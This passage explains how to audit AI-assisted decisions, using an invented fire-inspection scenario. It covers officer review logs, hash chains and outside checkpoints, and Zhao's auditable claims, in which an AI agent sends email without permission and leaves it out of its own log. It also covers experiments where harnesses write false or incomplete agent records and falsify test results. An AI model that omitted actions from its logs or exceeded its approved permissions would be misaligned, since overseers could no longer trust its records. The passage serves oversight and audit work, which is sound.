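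People can also become more accurate just by following the AI more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who always followed it would have scored 75%. More detailed advice together with explanations raised the share of cases in which people were right to follow or overrule the AI from 61.8% to 66.9%. They improved because they followed it more often, not because they got better at recognising its errors.

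The fire service should therefore measure how often officers using its own screen accept good recommendations and how often they accept bad ones. A change to the screen improves their judgement only if it widens the gap between the two rates.

### Recording the person's side

An auditor can't measure those rates without a record of what the officer saw and did. Suppose the crews were due to leave at 07:30. The officer opened the list at 07:00, accepted all five buildings 12 seconds later without opening any source, and typed "OK" as the reason. None of these entries is enough to show that the list went unreviewed.

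| Entry | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the screen | This information was in front of the officer | Whether the officer looked at it |
| Sources opened | The officer opened the document | Whether the officer read it, or already knew what it said |
| Time available and time spent | Whether a review was possible | What the officer did in that time |
| The officer's own judgement, entered first | Whether the recommendation changed the officer's mind | Whether the first judgement was a serious one |
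| Acceptance, change or refusal, with a reason | What the officer decided | Whether the stated reason was the real one |
| Authority | Who was allowed to decide | Whether refusing was realistic |

Five sentences of 20 words take about 25 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so in 12 seconds the officer probably didn't read them all. But the officer may have already seen the list on a colleague's screen, or may know the buildings well. A long viewing time proves even less, because the officer may not have been looking at the screen. The time available matters as much as the time spent, because a 12-second viewing may reflect the officer's choice if 30 minutes were available, or the service's time limits if only 15 seconds were.

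In Warren and colleagues' experiment, whether people opened the sources was a poor guide to the quality of their decisions. Of the people who received no written explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received one. Yet all three groups accepted wrong verdicts at similar rates, between 32% and 39%.

**The person's own judgement.** A common measure of automation bias counts the cases in which someone switches from a right answer to the system's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) traces this measure to Goddard and colleagues. An auditor can count these cases only if the person recorded a judgement before seeing the recommendation. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) presents a document evaluation tool that enforces this by withholding the AI's assessment until reviewers have finished their own.

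Evidence also suggests that the order affects the decision itself. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people's ratings more when they came before the reviews than after. But putting the AI second may not always be better. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when given before the physicians formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Making people commit first protects their judgement from bad advice but can also make them slow to accept good advice.

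A duty officer can't rank 400 buildings in a morning. Instead, on one morning a week, the screen could first show ten buildings in random order, five from the list and five others, with their register data but no scores. The officer would mark five to visit and then see the list. If the officer keeps marking buildings at random to reach the list sooner, this can be detected because the choices won't match either the ranking or what inspectors find.

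**Changes and refusals.** *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes keeping the original recommendation, the exact changes, the result, the reviewer, the reason and the time. It also has a field for whether the person refined or replaced the decision. An officer who reorders the five visits to shorten the drive is still visiting the recommended buildings, but one who swaps Building 132 for another is changing the recommendation itself. If the log records both only as "changed", a reader can't tell whether the list was badly presented or wrong.

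A typed reason may be a formality, as it was when the platform filled a compulsory field with "empty". An auditor learns nothing from "OK" or from a sentence that officers paste every day. "Crew reports gas bottles in the yard" is much better evidence of thought, because it contains a fact that wasn't on the screen and that someone can check. The service shouldn't demand a reason for every acceptance, or it will collect hundreds of empty ones. But asking for reasons only when the officer refuses makes agreeing the easier choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. Letting officers tap a reason from a short list would keep that effort small.

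**Authority.** *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes that the record show who gave approval, with what authority and on what information. It also requires a rule for when nobody is available. If the fire service's list takes effect automatically at 07:30, the entry must read "no response", not "approved". The record should also show what the officer could change without asking anyone, since a person who needs a superior's consent to refuse is not really the one deciding. A confirmation logged by the system itself is weaker evidence than an authorisation recorded by someone else.

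### Approval and understanding

None of these entries shows that the officer understood the recommendation. An officer who read every word about Building 132 would still have approved it for the wrong reason, because the sentence beside it was misleading. The service can test understanding by occasionally asking officers, after they decide, why a building was listed and what the system left out. Wrong answers from several officers would suggest a problem with the screen rather than with the officers.

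*LAAF* (2026) distinguishes ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence. It warns that reviewers slip into ceremonial review when they have too much to review or when the output reads fluently. A single record can't reliably show which kind of review took place, but patterns over many decisions can help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing how often a person overrides a system with how often the system is wrong, so someone who never overrides a fallible system would count as not reviewing it.

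That rule is too strict for the fire service. Inspectors found no hazard in 20 of the 50 buildings, but the officer couldn't have known this from a desk and could have reviewed the cases carefully and still accepted all 50. The comparison is fair only for errors that a reviewer could have detected with the information available. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that frequent overrides don't prove good review either. Someone has to read a sample of the cases.

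Planting errors is a clearer test of whether officers check the list. The service could add a building that was demolished last month and see whether the officer notices, with a supervisor ready to remove it before a crew leaves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If officers catch two of ten, the approval step is adding little, however complete the log is. Staff should know that the service plants errors, even if they don't know when.

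### What monitoring does to staff

People behave differently when someone can see how they use an AI system. In a field experiment for *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), 450 freelance workers sorted images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator's rating helped decide who would be invited back at double pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

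Observed workers switched answers in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for unobserved workers, and they were less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%). They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they were no better at choosing when to switch. Their overall accuracy was lower because they turned down useful advice. Telling them that the evaluator knew about their good track record did not help.

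Their fear had some basis. Almog later had workers rate one another and paid each rater based only on the rated person's future accuracy. The raters penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer.

These were freelancers on a half-hour job, and a duty officer with a permanent post may care less about appearing independent. But the result shows a problem with using override rates as evidence. If officers think their chief sees refusals as a sign of diligence, they will refuse some buildings for show, and the record will reflect their wish to look careful. They will refuse too few if refusals bring awkward questions.

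The service can reduce this effect by limiting who sees what. A supervisor needs totals for the whole team, such as the share of planted errors caught. Only an investigator needs one officer's viewing times, and only for a decision under investigation. The service should tell staff in writing what it records, who can read it and whether it can affect their pay or promotion. It should avoid collecting detail that nobody plans to use, such as every mouse movement.

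### Blame for the last person in the chain

Recording the officer's 12 seconds in detail also risks injustice. After the fire at Building 217, the log would show who accepted the list, when, and how quickly. It would show less precisely who decided to drop buildings with a blank field from the list, or who left the field blank. Investigators tend to follow the available evidence, and most of it would concern the person with the least control over the result.

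A copy of the screen proves that the officer never had the chance to choose Building 217, so the record that exposes the officer can also protect them. To do that, it has to cover earlier decisions as thoroughly as the last one. For rule set 7, the service should record who approved it, the date, the reason, the alternatives they considered and how long they spent on it. It should also record officers' working conditions, including how many lists each officer handles in a shift and whether anyone has refused a list without getting into trouble.

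## Protecting the record and testing whether it is complete

After the fire at Building 217, the software supplier might prefer that record FS-1042 showed a different reason beside the building's number, and the duty officer might prefer that it showed 12 minutes instead of 12 seconds. An investigator therefore needs to know whether anyone has altered the stored entries since the system wrote them (integrity) and whether the log contains every event that it should (completeness). A log can have integrity without completeness, because protecting the stored entries does not add an event that was never logged.

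Building 217 is not a missing entry, because the system left it off the list but logged the exclusion.

### A hash chain with three entries

Engineers usually protect a log with hashes, which the fire service may already use in place of personal data. Changing one letter of an entry changes its hash completely. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's hash from the previous entry's hash, the entry's own number and its text:

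hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and eᵢ is the text of entry i. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses a fixed word instead, such as "GENESIS" in a prototype by Ojewale and colleagues. A simplified log for the morning in the example could look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| No. | Time | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
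| 1 | 05:00 | System loads register copy R-1042, with 400 buildings | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 05:01 | System issues the list and files 395 exclusions, with Building 217 under "missing data" | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3 | 07:00 | Officer accepts all five buildings | b40a | 19f3 |

Suppose someone changes the reason for Building 217 to "24-month rule". A checking program recomputes the hash of entry 2 from the new text and gets e852, which doesn't match the recorded hash, b40a. If the person also replaces b40a with e852, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 still lists b40a as its previous hash. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, the checking program reports whether the first fault is a gap in the numbering, a broken link or an altered entry.

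The person can get around this by recomputing the hashes of both entries, which makes the chain valid again. Anyone with full control of the log can do this almost instantly. A digital signature makes it harder. The system signs each hash with a secret key as it writes the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the secret key can't sign the new hashes, but an administrator who has the key can.

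An outside checkpoint also detects tampering by the administrator. At 08:00, the service sends the number of entries (3) and the last hash (19f3) to someone it doesn't control, such as the city archive. If anyone rewrites the log later, the hash of entry 3 will no longer match the archive's copy. The checkpoint also reveals whether someone has deleted entries from the end of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains of its own audit log that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If somebody deleted the third entry here, the first two would therefore still pass every internal check.

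| What someone does | Hash chain alone | Chain with a signature on each hash | Chain with an outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits entry 2 only | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Edits entry 2 and recomputes the hashes | Not detected | Detected, unless the person has the key | Detected |
| Deletes entry 3 | Not detected | Not detected | Detected |
| Never writes an entry for an event | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

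A checkpoint protects only what the log contains when the service sends that checkpoint. If someone rewrites the log at 07:30, a checkpoint sent at 08:00 will not show the change. The service should therefore send one checkpoint when it issues the list and another when the officer acts.

Checking a chain means reading every entry, which is slow for very large logs. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arrange the hashes in a tree instead. The program hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. To prove that an entry is one of 16 in the tree, the operator needs to supply only four other hashes, as *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) shows. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed 3 kilobytes for this proof, compared with 800 megabytes for a chain. The fire service writes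 so few entries that it doesn't need a tree.

Tampering with a log of any size goes undetected if nobody checks the log. A dishonest operator can also keep two versions of a log, each valid, and show each to different people. To catch this, the people who hold checkpoints have to compare them.

None of these methods reveals an event that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains with checkpoints on a public blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

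### Fixing a claim before checking it

Whether a log is complete depends on what it is supposed to contain. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts a rule from professional auditing, where an auditor has to agree on suitable criteria and obtainable evidence before accepting the work. A claim about an AI agent is auditable only if it fixes four things in advance:

- the policy and its version
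- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test before anyone examines the records. Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that one action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records capture every action within that scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record, so the organisation learns what to record next time.

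Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm whose AI agent emails documents. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. The narrower, auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 fell within a permission that named the recipient and the attachment and that a person had approved beforehand. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records the permissions, and a mail gateway records the deliveries.

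| Email | What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three records agree on the recipient and the attachment, and a person approved the permission four seconds before delivery | Complied |
| tx-23 | The agent logged a confirmation from its chat window. The gateway delivered the email. The server's log is complete and has no permission for it | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no permission, and the server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage | Undecidable |
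| A fourth email | The gateway shows a delivery from the agent's account that isn't in the agent's signed and valid log. People may also use that account | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 is enough to contradict the claim about March. A person apparently clicked "confirm", but only the agent's own interface recorded the click, so the record shows just that the interface registered something under that person's account. A permission on the authorisation server is stronger evidence because the agent can't write it and it names the recipient and attachment that the person approved.

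The fire service has the same weakness if its only evidence of approval is entry 3, which the recommendation system wrote. A separate order in the dispatch system, issued under the officer's login and naming the five buildings, would be better evidence. An order that read only "list approved" wouldn't show which list the officer approved, and someone could change the list between the approval and the crews' departure.

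### Why the audited party's own records can't support a claim

Zhao also proves that records written only by the audited party can't support a claim of full compliance. The proof compares two possible versions of March in which the agent's log lists the same emails, all sent with permission. In the first version, the agent sent no other emails. In the second, it sent one more without permission and left it out of the log. The claim is true only in the first version, but the auditor has identical records in both. Answering "supported" would be wrong in the second version and answering "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the auditor can only answer "undecidable".

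Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints make no difference, because the two logs are identical down to the last hash.

The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never logs one that didn't happen, and that independent parties accurately record whatever passes through them. In practice, independent logs contain errors. Zhao presents the result as a minimum requirement, so adding an independent record doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict. For instance, the agent might be able to send email without going through the gateway. Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent.

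### "Every exclusion was logged with its reason"

Suppose the fire service makes this claim about the morning of record FS-1042. Zhao's four elements could look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Logging rule 2: every registered building that is not on the list has an entry with a reason code, and the code fits the building's data |
| Actions and period | Every building left off the list in run FS-1042 |
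| Records and writers | Exclusion file (recommendation system). Export of the register at 05:00 (the city's database team). Copy of the displayed list (display server, run by the city's IT department) |
| Decision rule | Supported if every building in the export is either on the displayed list or in the exclusion file, and rerunning the stored model and rules on the export gives the same codes. Contradicted if a building is in neither place or has the wrong code. Otherwise undecidable |

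The system's daily check can't settle this claim by itself, because the system supplied both the groups and the total of 400 that they added up to. If the import program had failed on one row before the count, the system would have counted 399 buildings, sorted them into groups that added up to 399, and passed its own check, even though the city's export had 400 rows. The auditor should compare the system's records with the export by building number as well as by total, because one lost building and one duplicate would leave the total unchanged.

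If a building is missing from both the list and the exclusion file, the auditor still has to rule out that someone removed its entry afterwards. The auditor can use the checkpoint for this if entry 2 of the chain contains the exclusion file's hash. If everything matches the archive's copy, the entry was already missing when the service sent the checkpoint, which contradicts the claim.

If the city kept no export, the claim can't be decided either way, even if all 395 reasons in the exclusion file look correct. If every building and code matches, the match supports the claim, but only for that morning. The result doesn't cover a workshop that was never on the register. That is an omission in the recommendation and needs the tests for such omissions.

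### Reading a record that has only one writer

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an experienced investigator could notice gaps in a record by reading it carefully, using the records of AI agents that write software. The program that runs such an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the language model and its tools and also writes the record of what happened. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, and in all of them the harness was the only writer. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept only an append-only log that the harness itself wrote. Language models made these judgements from the source code, and two models from different companies agreed on 15 of the 16.

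The researchers then ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks, twice each, for 140 runs. Three language models read the records and had to name the fault the agent had been working on. They also read 115 of the records and 115 copies in which the researchers had removed, changed or added one item, without knowing which were altered. Human volunteers did similar tasks.

| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered copy altered | Called an unaltered record altered |
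|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records were clearly useful, since the models named the fault in at most 17% of runs when they had only the finished code. But a reader can find the right answer in a record without noticing that somebody has changed it. Claude Sonnet 5, the most reliable reader, missed half of the alterations. Gemini flagged more, but it also flagged two in five unaltered records. The researchers had refined the alterations until another model could not pick out the altered copy when it saw both side by side.

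The reader models also overestimated how much of their evidence had independent support. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on and label the quotations that had support beyond the agent's own words. The share of quotations they labeled this way was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share that had such support.

In another test, the researchers gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

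Gaps also occur when no one interferes with the record. When a model sent several tool requests in one reply, a widely used harness called SWE-agent rejected the reply without recording it or the rejection. SWE-agent's records contained nothing false and appeared complete, but they lacked requests in 19 of 28 runs with one model, for this or a similar reason.

### What a second writer adds

The researchers found the gaps in SWE-agent's record by using a second writer, a component outside the harness's control that kept its own record. It logged every message between the harness and the model, every program the agent started and every file that changed. A program then compared the two records. An item found only in the second writer's record was probably a gap in the harness's record, and an item found only in the harness's record was probably false or altered.

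In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms in the 84 unaltered records, though it found more of SWE-agent's real gaps there. In an earlier test with records from all five harnesses, it found 109 of 115 alterations. With only the exceptions the researchers had planned, it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. After they added more exceptions for harmless differences, it flagged one. A fire service should expect similar false alarms at first.

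A second writer can also receive false information. In 14 runs, the researchers changed the output of any failing software test to "passed" before it reached either the model or the record. The second writer's log of messages then contained the same falsehood as the harness's record. Its log of the programs themselves exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change. This is a reason to record what a system did as well as what it wrote.

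Dai and colleagues used programming tasks of up to seven minutes and assumed that the harness couldn't reach or avoid the second writer's log. In the strictest test, they enforced this by blocking every other network connection. They didn't test a system that recommends options to a person, but such a system also has to fetch its data and display its results, and other software can keep a record at both points.

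| Possible second writer | What it records | What a comparison could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Data source: the register database | Each request for data, the number of rows sent and their hash | Buildings or values that were lost or changed during import |
| Display layer: the server behind the officer's screen | Each list that it displayed, with the time | A run that is missing from the log, or a list that changed after the system logged it |
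| Case-management system: the inspection bookings | Each visit, who booked it and why | Visits that came from no recorded list, or a recorded approval that led to no visits |
| Provider of the language model | Its own copy of each request and reply | A logged prompt or sentence that differs from the real one |

Suppose the display server logged two lists that morning, one at 05:01 and one at 06:12, but the recommendation log contains only the first. Somebody may have run the system again with different settings and given the officer the second list. Or the recommendation log might show an acceptance at 07:00, but the case-management system has no matching bookings. The crews may have gone to an emergency instead, or the entry may be false. When records disagree like this, a person has to find out why.

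All records of a run need the same run number, such as FS-1042, or the program can't match them. Comparing the records daily catches a broken log early enough to repair it.

Records can independently confirm one another only if no one person controls them all. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log kept within the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator. If one administrator can edit the recommendation log, the display server and the bookings, agreement among the three isn't independent confirmation. The language model's provider can offer a separate check because the fire service can't alter the provider's copies. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 requests and replies, and every one was identical to their second writer's version. The provider can't confirm the risk model's scores, however, because the service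 computes those itself.

The service can test the comparison by deliberately damaging copies of old records. Zhao proposes deleting entries or fields from records with known faults, signing the shortened log again and counting how often the auditor reaches the right verdict. The score should also count the cases where "undecidable" was the right answer, so that auditors aren't rewarded for guessing.

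### When people adjust the records

Staff write some of the most important entries, such as the officer's reason for refusing a building, and they may have an incentive to record them inaccurately. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. Twenty-three reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed large numbers of entries to meet their performance targets, then changed them back after the audit.

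Chappidi and colleagues list falsification among the things that staff might do, along with delaying entries and describing events favourably, but they didn't measure how often any of these happens. They recruited the survey respondents through an online platform, and the answers describe colleagues' behaviour second-hand. Evasion also has innocent causes, such as the lack of technical skill that one respondent blamed. Of the 58 respondents who had seen record-keeping change their organisation, 50 considered the change positive.

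A hash chain would have exposed the changes made before the audit. Staff can't overwrite an entry without breaking the chain, so each correction has to be a new entry, and the auditor would see one set of changes before the audit and the opposite set afterwards. A chain doesn't protect against an entry that was false from the start. If the officer types "phoned the prevention office, date confirmed" without phoning anyone, the chain preserves the false statement. The telephone system keeps its own list of calls, which could serve as a second record.

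Collecting more data about staff is a poor answer to this, because closer monitoring gives them more to evade. In the survey, 16 respondents had found problems such as missing details or irrelevant information in their organisation's records, and 16 said their organisation had to record things it would prefer not to. The service should look at the fields that staff most often leave blank or fill with the same phrase, because it may be asking for something they don't know or don't have time to write.

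### Who may read and delete the record

An administrator who can switch off logging or delete entries can hide their own mistakes, so the people who run the recommendation system shouldn't also manage its log. The controls in NIST SP 800-53, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, include storing audit records on a physically separate system, letting only a small group of privileged users manage logging, and requiring two people to approve a deletion. Another option is storage that lets a program write each entry only once.

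In the fire service, officers could read the main record and add their own decisions or corrections. Investigators could read everything about the runs under investigation but change nothing. Nobody could delete an entry alone. After the three-year retention period, the head of fire prevention and the city's data protection officer could approve its deletion together, unless an investigation is still open.

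Deleting whole entries would break the chain. The design in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the entries, and adds a new entry to record the erasure. The chain stays valid because its hashes cover a short code for the contents rather than the encrypted contents. An auditor can still confirm that a decision took place and what its outcome was.

### What an outside auditor can get from a supplier

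The system's supplier may hold much of the evidence on its own computers. It may refuse to hand over the model or logs that contain other customers' data, and it has little reason to cooperate after a fire. The service should therefore settle access in the contract. Zhao advises buyers to ask suppliers to state each claim in auditable form, name the writer of every record behind it, and confirm that the buyer or its auditor can obtain those records. If a supplier advertises "tamper-proof logs", the buyer should ask which record the system doesn't write itself.

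Similar questions apply to claims about test results. Zhao gives the example of a set of rules for finding AI agents with more access than they need. The rules scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, but their scores on the six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. A rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601 overall. A buyer who saw only the overall score would not know how little the rules added, or how badly they did on some of the data. Buyers should ask for the results from each source, the score of a simple alternative and the exact version that the supplier tested.

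For run FS-1042, the contract should at least give an outside auditor the complete log with its hashes, the exclusion and score files, and the rules and prompts in force that morning. If the supplier won't release the risk model, the auditor could send it the stored inputs and watch it run the recorded version. This is weaker evidence, because the auditor has to trust that the version is the same. The auditor could check this if a hash of the model file had been sent to the city archive when the service first installed the model. The auditor should collect the second writers' records directly from the city or the language model's provider, because a copy that passes through the supplier is no longer independent.

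If the supplier refuses to provide a record or has lost it, the auditor should call the verdict undecidable rather than treat the gap as proof that the system broke the rules. The report should name the record that would have settled the claim and who failed to provide it. Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a separate finding. This prevents a supplier from turning missing evidence into a clean result and gives the service something specific to demand when the contract comes up for renewal.

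## Using the records in after-action review and to assign responsibility

After the fire at Building 217, the service has to find out what to change and who should be held responsible. Both inquiries use the same records but need different rules. The US Army has a method for working out what to change that many other organisations have copied.

### The after-action review

The Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s for training exercises. The soldiers who took part meet with a facilitator and discuss what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to keep or change. The Army's 1993 manual, *A Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews*, distinguishes this from a critique, in which a senior officer tells everyone what they did wrong. Junior soldiers speak too, because nobody saw the whole exercise. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and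 Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples and found that such debriefs improved performance by 20 to 25% on average.

The soldiers can explain what they were trying to do. An AI system's account of its own reasons is much less reliable, so Dodge, Khanna and colleagues adapted the method in *After-Action Review for AI* (2021). In their version, AAR/AI, people assess an AI agent by watching it work in short stretches. They first agree on the rules of the review and learn what the agent is meant to achieve. Before each stretch, they write down what they think should happen. Afterwards they write down what happened, then why it happened, with the help of explanations that the system generates. At the end they record what they have learned, including whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them.

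Two small qualitative studies suggested that AAR/AI helped people organise their thoughts and consider the agent from more angles. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues then ran an experiment, reported in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022). People who knew strategy games looked for faults in an agent that played a strategy game, some using AAR/AI and some not. Those who used it found more faults and located them more precisely. They did better on every fault and were, on average, almost six times as likely to find a given fault.

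The agent was playing a game, and nobody's job depended on the answer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a fire investigation. But reviewers can easily write down what they expect before they look at the records. For example, before opening the exclusion file, the head of fire prevention could write what rule set 7 should do with a building whose use is unknown. If the answer is "send it to someone to check" and the file shows that the system dropped the building without telling anyone, the reviewers have already found a problem.

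### Reviewing the fire at Building 217

The review has seven steps: preserve the records, rebuild the timeline, establish what each person could have known, replay the run, test alternatives, classify the cause and decide on changes.

The service first suspends deletion of all records relevant to Building 217. It copies the files and checks their hashes against the city archive's checkpoints. It also asks the display server's operators and the language model's provider to keep their copies. This is urgent because a provider may delete old requests after a few weeks. Investigators should hear the duty officer's account before showing the officer the log, since people can easily mistake what they have just read for something they remember.

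The timeline combines entries from several writers:

| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months before the run | The owner converts a store into workshops. The city's planning department cancels the old use code and enters no new one | The department's own log and the dated register copies |
| 05:00 on the morning of the run | The system loads the register, in which Building 217 has a blank use code | Register copy R-1042 and the city's export |
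| 05:01 | The system drops the building for missing data and issues a list of five others | Exclusion file and display server |
| 07:00 | The officer accepts the list after 12 seconds | Recommendation log and dispatch order |
| The next 20 mornings | The system drops the building again | Records FS-1043 to FS-1062 |
| Three weeks after the run, 03:10 | The building burns | Fire report |

The table shows why the review shouldn't stop at FS-1042. The system had been dropping Building 217 every morning for 11 months.

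Next, the investigators establish what each person could have known. The copy of the screen shows that the officer saw five buildings, none of them Building 217. If the screen also let the officer click through to a list of the 40 buildings with missing data, the officer could have found Building 217 there, but nothing would have set it apart from the other 39. The head of fire prevention could see the daily count of buildings with missing data, which was 40. The planning department knew about the workshops.

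Investigators tend to judge this too harshly. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated how predictable it had been. To guard against this, the service can give the data on the 40 buildings to several colleagues who don't know which one burned and ask each to pick five to check. Someone choosing at random would pick Building 217 one time in eight. If the colleagues do no better, the data available that morning gave no useful warning about it.

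The auditor then reruns register copy R-1042 through risk model 3.2 and rule set 7. All 300 scores and 100 exclusions match the record, so the stored versions are enough to reproduce the result. The auditor can then change one thing at a time. Building 217 had a hazard value of 0.70. Its last inspection was eight years ago, which gives a value of 0.80 for time since inspection. Together these contribute 0.35 + 0.16 = 0.51 to its score. To pass the fifth building's score of 0.630, it needed an occupancy value above (0.630 − 0.51)/0.3 = 0.40.

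| Use code | Occupancy value | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, the old code | 0.20 | 0.570 | Not listed |
| Blank, with the register average filled in | 0.35 | 0.615 | Not listed |
| Workshop, the actual use | 0.50 | 0.660 | Listed |

The building would have been on the list with the correct code, but not with the average filled in, which is a common remedy for missing data. The auditor should repeat the test for the other mornings because the cut-off changes from day to day.

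Even if the building had been on the list, the fire might still have happened. Inspectors found hazards in 60% of the listed buildings they visited. They might have missed the hazard that caused this fire, or the owner might not have fixed it in time.

Investigators can classify the cause using a distinction from inquiries into harm in war. Just Security's 2023 article *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* distinguishes malicious conduct, technical faults and systemic problems, meaning underlying causes that could lead to further incidents. It adds that critics accuse states of too often calling systemic problems accidents. The cause at Building 217 was systemic. Every program worked as designed, but a blank field removed the building from consideration, and nobody was assigned to fill it in. The other 39 buildings are in the same position.

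The last step is to decide on changes. A change that would have put Building 217 on the list may still be a bad one. Suppose the program gave every building with a blank use code the highest occupancy value, and 11 of the 40 then scored above 0.630. Those 11 could take most of the list's five places from buildings with known problems. The service should test each proposal on a year of stored runs and count both the buildings it would have added and the hazardous ones it would have displaced. The 30-day limit on unscored buildings is a better change because it would have sent Building 217 to a clerk about ten months before the run without displacing any other building. Each change also needs a named person, a deadline and a later check that it worked.

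### When a replay gives a different answer

The replay matched because a weighted sum gives the same result every time. The sentences on the officer's screen came from a language model, and rerunning the same prompt may produce different ones.

One reason is that many systems choose each piece of text partly at random. Turning the randomness off doesn't always make the answers identical. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had sent one prompt to the language model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with randomness off and received 80 different answers. The answers began to differ only after the first 102 pieces of text.

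The cause is how computers round numbers. A computer that keeps four digits gets 1,000 from (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4, but 1,001 from 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4). Servers process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. When two possible next words are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide between them, and everything after that word may change. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. An organisation that runs its own model could do the same. A customer of a hosted model depends on the supplier to do it, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time of the review.

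If an auditor replays the request and the model doesn't produce the recorded sentence, that doesn't show that someone falsified the log. A sentence that fails to appear in 20 replays could still have had up to about a 14% chance of appearing in each one (1 − 0.05^(1/20), with 95% confidence). To check that the model wrote the logged sentence, the auditor needs the provider's copy of the output.

Repeated runs can still show what influenced the model. Suppose the auditor replays the Building 132 prompt 20 times, and 17 of the resulting sentences mention repeated violations. The auditor then neutralises the violation count and the compliance flag and runs the prompt another 20 times, and only two sentences mention them. Those two inputs made the wording more likely, but nobody can prove that they produced the one sentence the officer read.

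If the model is no longer available, the auditor has only the stored prompt and text. Running the prompt on the model's successor shows how the successor behaves. That may help in deciding what to change, but it is poor evidence about what happened that morning.

### What a thinner log would have suggested

If the service had kept only the inputs, the five names and the officer's acceptance, a reviewer would have seen Building 217 in the input but not on the list, and would probably have concluded that the model had underrated it. The 12-second approval would have suggested that the officer had accepted the list without checking it. The service might then have retrained the model and disciplined the officer, but the system would still have dropped the same 40 buildings the next morning.

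With the full record, the reviewer can rule out both conclusions, because the model never scored the building and the officer never saw it. Other entries would have pointed to other causes:

| Cause | What the record would have shown | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Stale source | The system scored Building 217 as storage. The code was years old, and the planning department had already recorded the workshops | Set a maximum age for the use code |
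| Narrow ranking margin | The building ranked sixth with 0.628, behind a building with 0.630 | Show near ties and let the officer choose |
| Overstated confidence | The screen put the chance of a hazard at 10%, so the officer skipped the building. Inspectors had found hazards in 30% of buildings with that label | Correct the conversion table |
| Ignored warning | The screen showed the building in red with a crew's report of gas bottles, and the officer removed it without a reason | Find out why, starting with the time available and the number of false warnings |

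These causes can occur together. For example, a stale code could have produced the narrow margin. The reviewer should correct one fault at a time in the replay and see which correction changes the list.

### Learning and accountability

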